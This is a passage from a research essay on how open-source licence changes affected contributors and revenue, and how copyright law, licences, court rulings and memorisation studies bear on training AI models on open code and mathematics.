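*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) compares the year before relicensing with the year after in four projects: MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's dashboard program Kibana, and Schema Registry, Confluent's tool for keeping data formats consistent between programs. A count of contributors can miss changes in how much each person does, so the study sorts them into core, regular and occasional contributors and separates the vendor's staff from outsiders.

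Koch used similar levels, with definitions from CHAOSS. Core contributors are the people who together make 80% of a quarter's contributions, regular contributors make the next 15%, and casual contributors make the last 5%. Because the levels are relative, the next busiest people would become the core if the busiest all left. The size of the core is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone has left. Detecting departures requires following individuals from one level to another.

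Lumbard and colleagues found no mass exodus of outside core contributors. Some core contributors did less after the change, while some previously inactive people became active. The vendors' staff made most of the commits both before and after. Overall activity was mostly stable or slightly down, so they suggested that relicensing may stall a community's growth. The lack of an exodus fits Foster's counts for Elasticsearch and Terraform, where outsiders had contributed little before the change. Redis, the project where an exodus did happen, was not among the four projects they studied. The evidence on activity is less clear, because in Foster's data HashiCorp's employees made two-thirds more commits to Terraform in the year after the change than in the year before.

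One year on each side of a licence change is also too short to separate its effect from an existing trend. In Foster's figures, Elastic's employees made about an eighth fewer commits to Elasticsearch in the year after the change. Koch followed the project month by month from 2010 to the end of 2022 and separated seasonal swings from the long-term trend. Commits had peaked in 2019, were already falling when Elastic changed the licence in February 2021, and kept falling afterwards.

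Koch had expected less activity, fewer people joining, more people leaving, and work concentrated among fewer people and in the owner's hands. He found some support only for the last of these. At MongoDB, for example, commits kept rising after the 2018 change, and more people both joined and left each month. His Redis data covers only the add-on modules that the company restricted in 2018 and 2019. At most eight people joined them in any month, so a few departures could look like a trend.

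A much larger sample gives no general rule either. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, examined about 23,600 projects that had switched between permissive licences and what they call restrictive ones, mostly copyleft. They compared the year after each project adopted its first licence with the year after it adopted its latest. Projects in C and C++ that moved to permissive terms tended to lose activity relative to those that moved the other way, while Python projects tended to grow. The effects were mostly modest, and even with age and language included, the statistical model explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in any outcome. Source-available licences are almost absent from the sample, so the results bear on a move from MIT to the GPL or AGPL but hardly at all on a move like MongoDB's. At least for C programs,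 they give no sign that copyleft puts contributors off.

The claim that restrictive licences drive contributors away therefore holds for Redis, where outsiders had made most of the commits and had employers willing to pay them to continue elsewhere. The other projects had too little outside work for a large loss. None of these studies can measure how many people would have joined if the licence had stayed open.

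### Revenue and share prices

RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compares the finances of four vendors before and after their licence changes: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Revenue rose after each change, but no faster than before. Market value followed no common pattern, growing enormously at MongoDB and moderately at Elastic but falling at HashiCorp. None of the four was profitable at the time. RedMonk disclosed that three of them were its clients, but the findings are hardly favourable to them.

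A steady growth rate could mean that the new licence had no effect, or that it prevented a slowdown that competition from Amazon would otherwise have caused. We could tell which only by knowing what each vendor would have earned under its old licence, and RedMonk notes that there is "no time machine" for finding that out.

The four cases are also hard to compare. Confluent changed its licence in December 2018, two and a half years before it was listed, so its record as a listed company begins after the change. MongoDB had been listed for only a year when it changed its terms. American interest rates were near zero when Elastic announced its new licence in January 2021 and above 5% when HashiCorp did so in August 2023. Higher rates lower the share prices of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, as these companies' were. By 2024 IBM was buying HashiCorp, and a takeover target's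 share price mostly follows the offer. Meanwhile, businesses were moving their databases to the cloud, which raised the revenue of almost any company selling a hosted service.

Four companies are too few for any statistical method to separate these influences from the effect of the licence. Comparing them with similar vendors that kept their licences would help, but there are few of them, and the vendors that felt least threatened by cloud providers were probably also the least likely to change. The owners also chose when to change, and if a company restricts its licence when growth is weakening, a simple comparison can make the new licence look harmful even if it helped.

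The best evidence that restrictions pay comes from Buoyant, which never changed its licence. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) reports that Buoyant put Linkerd's stable releases behind a paywall and announced eight months later, in October 2024, that it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable. Buoyant used some of the money to hire more maintainers. The figures are its own, and a company whose revenue had fallen would have been less likely to announce it. Buoyant's approach also differed from that of Elastic or Redis, because it charged its own users for the convenience of ready-made packages. MongoDB and Elastic were trying to win back customers from Amazon, which could keep them with DocumentDB and OpenSearch.

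There is no good evidence yet that a licence aimed at cloud providers recovers income. RedMonk's comparison makes a large, immediate gain unlikely, but it would not show a modest gain or an avoided loss. Elastic and Redis have since added the AGPL as an option, so researchers can measure a second licence change at each company, though with the same difficulties.

### Projects that nobody owns

The financial comparisons are of little use for mathematics, because a formal library such as mathlib has no sales for a new licence to protect, and most mathematicians who object to closed models do not sell a competing product.

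The contributor studies are more useful, but they concern a different decision from the one AI companies make. An AI company that trains on mathlib does not control mathlib's licence, so contributors cannot escape the company by forking the library. A closer parallel would be a decision by mathlib's own maintainers to restrict use by AI companies. Mathlib has hundreds of contributors and no owning company, so in this respect it resembles Redis more than Elasticsearch. The Redis record suggests that experienced contributors who reject new terms can start work on a fork within days. Whether someone pays them matters a great deal. Valkey's contributors had their employers' public support, and OpenTofu's came largely from companies with a business to protect, but volunteer mathematicians would have to maintain a fork in their own time.

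Foster's method would transfer well to Mathlib, whose commits are also public. Matching those commits to employers would show how much AI companies contribute to a library they train on, though the companies' private work would remain hidden, as Amazon's does. Measuring whether closed models discourage mathematicians from sharing is harder. A before-and-after study needs a date, such as the day Elastic changed its licence, but AI models became useful to mathematicians gradually, over several years in which much else also changed.

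## What licence texts and court rulings say about AI training

Licence conditions don't apply to a use that the law allows without permission. AI training could fall under fair use in American law or a European exemption for some automated analysis. If a court decides that it falls under either, the company doing the training can ignore the licence, however strictly it is worded. The Creative Commons licences, which many papers use, explicitly state that they do not apply where an exception to copyright does.

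Companies that hosted GPL programs, unlike those whose AI training is fair use, needed the licence's permission. They avoided its requirement to share source code only because they never distributed copies. Authors could close that gap by adding a licence condition, as the AGPL and the SSPL show. A new condition would not restrict training that is fair use, because the company does not need the licence.

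Where someone does need permission, American courts enforce licence conditions even on work that is free. The leading American case is still Jacobsen v. Katzer, decided by the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in August 2008. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran an open project for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from the project into a commercial product and left out its authors' names and other notices the licence required. The court held that these requirements were limits on the copyright permission and not just promises, so copying without meeting them could be infringement. The distinction matters because a court can order an infringer to stop, while someone who breaks a promise usually owes compensation for the loss, which is hard to prove for free software. The judges also accepted that people who give code away have economic interests in it, such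 as reputation. The parties settled in 2010.

### Four items in one training run

Suppose a company collects a function under the GPL, a Lean lemma under Apache 2.0, a paper under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) and a paper under arXiv's own licence. It trains a model on all four and sells access to the model. The table shows what the company could owe each author if no legal exception covered any of these steps.

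| Item | Copying and training | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL function | Nothing, while the company keeps its copies private | Source code under the GPL, if the company publishes weights that contain the function | Notices and GPL terms, if an answer repeats the function |
| Apache 2.0 lemma | Nothing, while the company keeps its copies private | Notices and the licence text, if it publishes weights that contain the lemma | Notices and the licence text, if copyright protects the lemma at all |
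| CC BY paper | Nothing, while the company keeps its copies private | Credit, if it publishes weights that contain the text | Credit, a link to the licence and a note of any changes |
| Paper under arXiv's licence | Permission, which the licence does not give | Permission, if storing the text in the weights counts as copying | Permission, except for quotation and other uses the law allows |

The company would owe the first three authors nothing for the training itself, even if it lost the argument about fair use. The GPL and Apache conditions apply to copies that reach other people, and CC BY requires credit only when someone shares the material with the public. A company that trains a closed model on these works avoids the conditions in the same way as a company that hosts a GPL program.

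The author who granted the fewest rights therefore has the strongest claim. arXiv's own licence lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives other people no right to reuse it. Two of the Creative Commons licences arXiv offers forbid commercial use, which would presumably rule out training a model for sale. An author who chose the public-domain dedication has no claim. arXiv treats the choice as irrevocable for each posted version, so a mathematician who picked CC BY years ago to help readers cannot now withdraw that licence from AI companies.

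Whether the GPL covers a model's weights is the least settled question. It would apply only if the company published the weights and a court found that they contain GPL code or that the model is a work based on it. The court would then have to decide what counts as the model's source code, which the GPL defines as the preferred form for making changes. For a model, that might mean the weights alone or might include the training data. These questions don't arise for a company that keeps its weights private. The AGPL could apply to such a company, because customers use the model over a network, but only if a court accepted that a model is a modified version of a program it was trained on. No court seems to have considered this.

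Output is a simpler case, because the company sends text to a customer. If an answer repeats a substantial part of one of the four items, the ordinary rules on copies apply, and a ruling that training is fair use would not by itself excuse the copy in the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often models repeat text that closely.

### Fair use in American courts

American judges weigh four factors when they decide whether a use of a copyrighted work is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Purpose and market effect have dominated the AI cases. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work and does not merely replace it.

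Two judges of the federal court for Northern California ruled for AI companies within two days in June 2025, for different reasons. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held on 23 June that training the Claude models on books was fair use, because the models learned from the books to produce something different. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books for a permanent library, and the company settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. Because of the settlement, no higher court has reviewed his ruling on training.

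On 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the use of their books to train Llama. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from a site that tracks these lawsuits, explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. Chhabria thought other authors might succeed by showing that a model floods the market with competing books, so the ruling protects Meta only against these thirteen. In June 2026 they asked him for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already disagreed on the question, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported.

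Neither ruling is much help to mathematicians who share their work. Anthropic paid because its copies were pirated, but anyone may lawfully download a paper from arXiv or a file from mathlib. Piracy would still be an issue for textbooks and journal articles that a company took from a pirate library. Market harm is also hard to show for a paper that was always free. A mathematician could argue that a closed model deprives her of reputation. The judges in Jacobsen accepted that interest for programmers, but no American court seems to have weighed the argument in a case about training.

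The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed. ROSS sold a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each had a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. For many of the questions, they used headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short statements of a point of law that Westlaw's editors place above each opinion. The passages graded as great were mostly the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

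On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair. ROSS set out to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a highly similar purpose. The decision upheld a February 2025 ruling by Stephanos Bibas. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes that ruling as the first by an American court on fair use and AI training data. Bibas found that the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favoured ROSS, but that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market mattered more.

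Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. The ROSS engine only returned existing passages, and the judges stressed that they were not deciding a case about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS also competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. But Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the analysis threatens generative AI companies too.

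The closest parallel to ROSS in open mathematics would be a company that trained on mathlib's own descriptions of its theorems to sell a rival search tool to Lean users. A company that sells a general model resembles ROSS much less. Courts in California are still considering cases about general models. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, in a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

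### Copilot and the missing notices

Open-source programmers brought their own case in November 2022, against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. Copilot, a paid tool that suggests code, was trained on billions of lines of public code, including all the public projects on GitHub. Many of those projects' licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without either.

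The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.* (2024) lists eight claims brought by programmers, including breach of contract for violating open-source licences. None was for copyright infringement, so the court never had to decide whether training on open-source code is fair use. One claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that forbids removing or altering the copyright information on a work. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim, and the programmers appealed before the rest of the case was over.

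The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepts that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so could sue. But he reasons that Copilot produces a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The programmers also argued that the companies had removed notices when they prepared the training data. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the judges declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not made it sufficiently clear that they were pursuing it. Other plaintiffs can still raise it.

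The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that often defends open software, welcomed the result. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. In New York the question is still open. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, reports that on 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed some claims about removed copyright information to proceed against OpenAI.

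A win for the programmers would have helped mathematicians, because it would have turned the custom of crediting authors into something close to a legal right whenever a model repeats an author's text. Authors can no longer use that route against a model's output in the Ninth Circuit, where most of the large American AI companies have their headquarters. Two contract claims against GitHub and its partners continue in the trial court. They raise the question, not settled in Jacobsen, of whether an author can enforce an open licence as a contract even when no copyright claim is available.

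### The European exception and its opt-out

A 2019 EU directive created copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations copy works to mine them for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for any purpose, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

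A Hungarian publisher's suit about Google's Gemini chatbot brought the European Court of Justice the question of whether training a language model counts as mining. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the court before it rules, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November. He advised the judges to leave the training question aside, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. His provisional answer was that training does involve copying works, but the mining exemption can cover those copies without interfering with the normal commercial use of the works or unreasonably harming their owners. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule (EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026)).

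The opinion was still a setback for Google, as Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported. Gemini fetches news articles when users ask questions and bases its answers on them, which Szpunar thought might breach the publishers' rights. The right in question would not protect a mathematician whose preprint a chatbot fetches, because it belongs to press publishers and the directive excludes scientific journals from it.

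Under Article 4, silence counts as consent, whereas mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration on AI asked for consent before use. An author who opts out must do so in a form that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can read. In a case about a photograph in an AI training set, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that an opt-out written in ordinary sentences might be enough. The appeal court decided in December 2025 that the photographer's opt-out had not been machine-readable when the photograph was copied in 2021. A note on the first page of a paper may therefore fail where a file of instructions for crawlers would succeed, and on arXiv the repository controls that file, not the author.

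Opting out also does little for openly licensed work. It removes the exemption, so the company needs permission again. But Apache 2.0 and CC BY already give permission to copy. Of the four authors in the example, only the one who used arXiv's own licence would gain the power to refuse.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content and to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends the copyright duty to companies that train their models elsewhere. Companies owe these duties to the regulator, so an author cannot sue for damages under them. She also cannot learn from the summary whether a company used her paper, because the European Commission's template requires companies to list the largest web domains they collected from,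 not individual works. She may well learn from it that a company used arXiv.

American law gives less weight to a machine-readable refusal. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. In the New York ruling that Barry Sookman discusses, Stein held that ignoring the file does not break the American ban on circumventing technical protections. The same line of text could therefore block the European exemption and have no effect under that American rule.

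### Whether the weights contain a copy

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held on 4 November that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to repeat the lyrics of nine German songs nearly word for word. The court concluded that the weights contained the lyrics, and that this was reproduction under copyright law even though nobody could read them there directly. It held that the mining exemption did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse a text, not lasting storage of the text. It also held OpenAI, not its users,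 responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

The Munich court's reasoning depends on evidence that the model can recite the work. Models more readily memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and famous lyrics appear on thousands of web pages. A model might also memorise a mathlib definition that many projects copy, but probably not a paper that appears once on arXiv and that few people quote. Even if a model could recite a work, the ruling would mainly help authors who had granted no licence, because the GPL, Apache 2.0 and CC BY all allow private copies, and a copy inside a closed model's weights is arguably private.

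### Why the theorem stays free

Even if authors won all of these disputes and a licence could forbid training altogether, a company could still hire mathematicians to read the papers, write out the theorems and methods in their own words, and train a model on the result. The authors would have no ground to object, because copyright does not protect the theorems and methods themselves.

The Supreme Court of the United States explained the rule in Baker v. Selden in 1879. Charles Selden had published a book on a new method of bookkeeping, and his widow tried to stop a competitor from selling account books for a similar method. The court held that the copyright covered Selden's explanation, and that anyone could use the method. An exclusive right to a method requires a patent, which the patent office grants only after checking that the method is new, and which expires much sooner than a copyright.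 If copyright covered a theorem, its author could control every later paper that used it until seventy years after her death.

A related doctrine, called merger, applies when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Protecting the words would then amount to protecting the idea, so courts protect neither. Merger matters for formal mathematics because, once mathlib has fixed its definitions, there may be only one or two natural ways to state a theorem in Lean. A long proof leaves its author more choices about which intermediate results to prove and in what order.

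The ruling against ROSS suggests how American judges might treat short formal statements, because a headnote is also a brief statement of something nobody owns. Westlaw's editors keep headnotes to 800 characters or fewer where possible and generally follow the court's own language, but Judge Montgomery-Reeves still found a creative spark in their work. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that supports authors who want their work to be widely read, argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. If other courts follow the ruling, someone who writes a Lean lemma would have a stronger copyright claim to it, but would also run more risk of infringement when restating someone else's.

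Bibas's finding of liability was also narrow, covering 2,243 headnotes for which the contractor's question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the court opinion the headnote summarised, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. If the contractor had read the opinions and written fresh questions, Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright claim. Training on rewritten mathematics would be safe for the same reason, and AI models can now do much of the rewriting, for code as well as text.

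### A copyleft licence for training

Existing copyleft licences predate generative AI, and their conditions do not mention training. In 2025 Grant Shanklin, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a new one, the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which adds to the GPL a requirement that anyone who trains a generative model on the code release the model on open terms. They hope this would give programmers more control over their work, encourage open AI development, and discourage companies from calling a model open when they have published only part of it.

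Such a licence has to define an open model. The Open Source Initiative's definition, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, partly because developers often have no right to republish it. Some free-software advocates consider this too weak, since nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. If a contextual copyleft licence used this definition, an AI company that trained a model on mathlib would have to publish the model, but not the private proofs it had added to the training set.

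One objection to the new licence is that free software has always let people use a program for any purpose, including training. Supporters can reply, much as Mitchell did for the SSPL, that the licence forbids nothing and only requires more sharing. But Perens's complaint that the SSPL reached into other software applies more strongly here. A model learns from billions of lines by many authors, so a single file under the new licence would set the terms for a product that barely depends on that file.

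The more serious objection is that the licence has no force where training needs no permission. If American appeals courts agree with Alsup that training is fair use, a company can train on the code and ignore the demand to publish. In the European Union, a company would need permission if the author had opted out of the data-mining exemption in a machine-readable way, and the licence could then require an open model in return. To enforce that condition, authors would have to find out which companies had used their code.

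Adoption would be difficult even there. Mathlib's maintainers could put later versions under such a licence, as Redis did with its own new terms, but companies could still train on the old ones. The GPL does not allow people to add further restrictions, so nobody could combine GPL code with code under the new licence unless one of the two licences made an exception. Google's ban on AGPL software suggests that large companies would filter out the affected files, which is easy when each one has a licence notice at the top. The proposers also warn that a published model is easier to misuse than a closed one, and they think the licence would need regulation alongside it.

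### The terms AI companies set for their customers

AI companies face a similar problem when a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Copyright gives the stronger model's owner little protection, because American law requires a human author and a model's answers may have none. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore rely on contracts. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid them to use its services to train competing models. A mathematician who pays for either service accepts this restriction, although the company may have trained the model on her papers without asking her.

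A contract can restrict uses that copyright cannot, because it depends on agreement. Two parties can agree to limit the use of facts, theorems or machine-written text that nobody owns, and fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, so if a customer posts Claude's answers on a public website, a stranger who finds them there is not bound by the customer's contract. A copyright owner, however, can act against strangers who do something the law reserves to the owner.

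Some website owners now sue AI companies for breach of contract. Reddit, a discussion site, sued Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. Copyright in the posts generally belongs to the users, so Reddit claimed breach of contract, among other things. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which federal law would override. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*. She did not decide whether Anthropic had broken any agreement. Alsup, in the same federal court, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, when he dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, because he thought X was trying to create a private copyright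 system.

arXiv or the mathlib maintainers could try the same method and ask every visitor to accept terms before downloading. They would have to give up some openness to do it, since readers and their software would need accounts or at least a page to click through. It would also work poorly for anything already under an open licence. Anyone who downloads mathlib may post a complete copy elsewhere under Apache 2.0, and an AI company could train on that copy without ever seeing the terms.

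## Experiments on what models copy, credit and rewrite

A programmer whose licence requires credit has her clearest claim when a model's answer repeats her code. Researchers can measure how often that happens by prompting a model and comparing its output with public code. Reported rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because the studies measure different things.

### Copied code and missing licences

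Xu et al. (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether 14 models give the correct licence when they reproduce open-source code. They first looked for a similarity standard strict enough to rule out independent creation. By that standard, even for the best models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the code was strikingly similar to an existing open-source implementation. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, particularly for copyleft code.

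Ding, Bi and colleagues at Meta found copying on a much larger scale in newer models (*E2E-SWE*, 2026). They built their test from 186 public code repositories. For each one, an engineer working with an AI model wrote a description of what the software should do, typically about 17,000 characters long. The tested model then had to write the whole program from an empty folder without internet access, and the researchers ran hidden tests on the result. To check whether the model was recalling the original, they measured the share of 12-token sequences in the new program that also occurred in the original repository, where tokens are the names, symbols and keywords that make up code.

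| Model | Highest overlap in any program | Programs over 50% | Programs over 75% | Attempts that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 | 61% |
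| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 11% | 0 | 0 | 45% |

The other five models also had no program above 50%. All 13 worked from the same descriptions, so the descriptions alone cannot have forced the copying. Training on public code does not automatically lead to copying either. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had no program above 50% and its later Opus 4.8 had 24, so something in how the company trained Opus 4.8 presumably made the difference. The study measured overlap from a single attempt per program and did not check whether the models reproduced the originals' licence notices.

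### Why the rate depends on the definition

Twelve tokens is about one line of code. Many lines, such as the start of a loop over a list, look the same in thousands of programs, so this rule counts some overlap that nobody would call copying. It also misses real copying. If a model renames a variable, every run containing that name stops matching. Plagiarism detectors such as JPlag ignore names and layout, so they catch renamed copies, but they miss code that does the same job with a different structure.

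The length of the match matters too, since a rule that requires 60 matching tokens will find far fewer copies than one that requires 12. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) trained their search tool on fragments of 60 tokens, a length suggested by an earlier study of copying.

The measured rate of copying also depends on the denominator. Ding and colleagues divide by the length of the new program, so a model that copies a tenth of a large library and writes nothing else scores 100%. Dividing by the length of the library would give 10%. Xu et al. count pieces of output, so one copied function in a hundred gives 1%, whatever its length.

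How much a model copies also depends on the prompt. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes the difference between text that some prompt can draw out of a model and text that appears when the prompt is the exact passage that preceded it in training. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote more than 70,000 functions. It was more likely to reproduce copyleft code when given more surrounding code, and less likely at a higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Results also vary when the prompt stays the same. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model may produce one verbatim passage of fifty tokens among hundreds of non-verbatim answers to the same prompt. An AI company could therefore report a low copying rate and an author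 a high one for the same model, both truthfully.

Licence information often disappears simply because people who republish data and models don't pass it on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Permissive licences survived to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, but every category of licence with real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. These figures cover the labels publishers attach to whole datasets and models, so they show how a copyleft condition can disappear even when a model never repeats a line of its training data.

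### Credit for mathematical ideas

Mathematical ideas are harder to compare than code because they have no fixed wording, and a model may use one correctly in notation its discoverer would not recognise. Nobody seems to have systematically tested whether models name the sources of the mathematics they use. The nearest substitute is the record of AI solutions to the Erdős problems, because volunteers have searched the literature for earlier versions of those solutions.

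In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalised them in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that some of these problems already had published solutions. Problem 397, for example, was a question from the 2012 test that China used to choose its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

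The mathematician Terence Tao's public wiki tracks such cases, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts them. By the lower of its two counts, the wiki lists 57 results that AI reached without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work, and 24 more for which somebody later found such work. So about three in ten of the AI results that at first looked new had a match in the literature, and the share can only grow as people keep searching for earlier work on the same results. Sources also differ on Google's agent Aletheia, which dealt with 13 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* classifies five of the solutions as apparently new and eight as already in print, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives four and nine.

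A match does not show that the model had learned the earlier proof, because mathematicians also rediscover old results and a strong model could well solve an olympiad question unaided. No one can prove that a result has no predecessor, either. After AI systems solved problem 728, KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore says only that no earlier solution had been found by the time of writing.

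Models can also be good at finding sources when someone asks them to. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems website had not marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others. The solutions were scattered across so many publications that most mathematicians had forgotten them, so finding them helped restore credit to the people who had earned it.

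But even a prominent result can omit credit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician who contributed to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) objected that closely related ideas already existed in the literature and that the AI-written paper did not reference them properly. This is one expert's judgement of one paper, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

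A model can use a method without being able to name its author because it learns the two from different passages. Suppose a mathematician introduced a counting trick in 1974 and 200 later papers used it, most of them with a phrase such as "by a standard argument". All these papers train the model to apply the trick correctly, but only the few that mention the author train it to produce her name. The weights don't record which papers changed them, so the model cannot look up where it learned the trick. If a user asks for the source, the model produces a name that fits the context, possibly that of someone more famous in the same field.

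A search tool only partly solves this. It finds papers that resemble the argument, possibly including the original, but cannot identify which paper the model learned from. Programmers have the same difficulty with generated code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches for the code's source and licence, but the tool can find only a likely origin.

### What one paper or library contributed

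For mathematicians who want a share of the credit or the revenue, the overlap between a model's output and their work is a poor guide to how much that work added to the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never had more than 14% overlap with an original repository, yet it solved 61% of the programming tasks, and it must have learned to program largely from other people's code. High overlap didn't improve results much either. Fable 5 did no better on programs where more than half of its code matched the original than on the rest, while Opus 5 did about ten percentage points better and Opus 4.8 about five.

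Tracing tools don't measure contribution either. Gurioli and colleagues built one that picks the 100 most similar snippets from a large collection, then ranks them by exact matches. They warn that a match does not show that the model memorised the snippet. They also left out code that does the same job in a different way, because the model may have generalised it from many sources, with no single source to find. The method needs access to the training data, which owners of closed models don't give.

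To measure what a particular work contributes, a company could in principle train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Researchers have used a version of this to study memorisation, measuring how much worse a model predicts a passage that was left out of its training. Doing this for every paper would be prohibitively expensive with a large model, and the results would be misleading. If fifty papers explain the same method, removing any one of them hardly changes the model, although removing all fifty might leave it unable to use the method. Each paper's measured contribution would be close to zero, and an AI company could truthfully tell each author that it didn't need her paper.

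The comparison is more promising for a large body of work with few substitutes. A company could train a model without mathlib or any file copied from it, then test how well the model writes Lean. Only the company could run this experiment, and it has little reason to publish a result that might strengthen a claim against it.

### Rewriting a program to change its licence

Copyright does not cover a program's function, so a person who writes new code with the same function can choose a new licence. Rewriting a whole library this way used to take skilled programmers months, but a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) can often do it in an afternoon.

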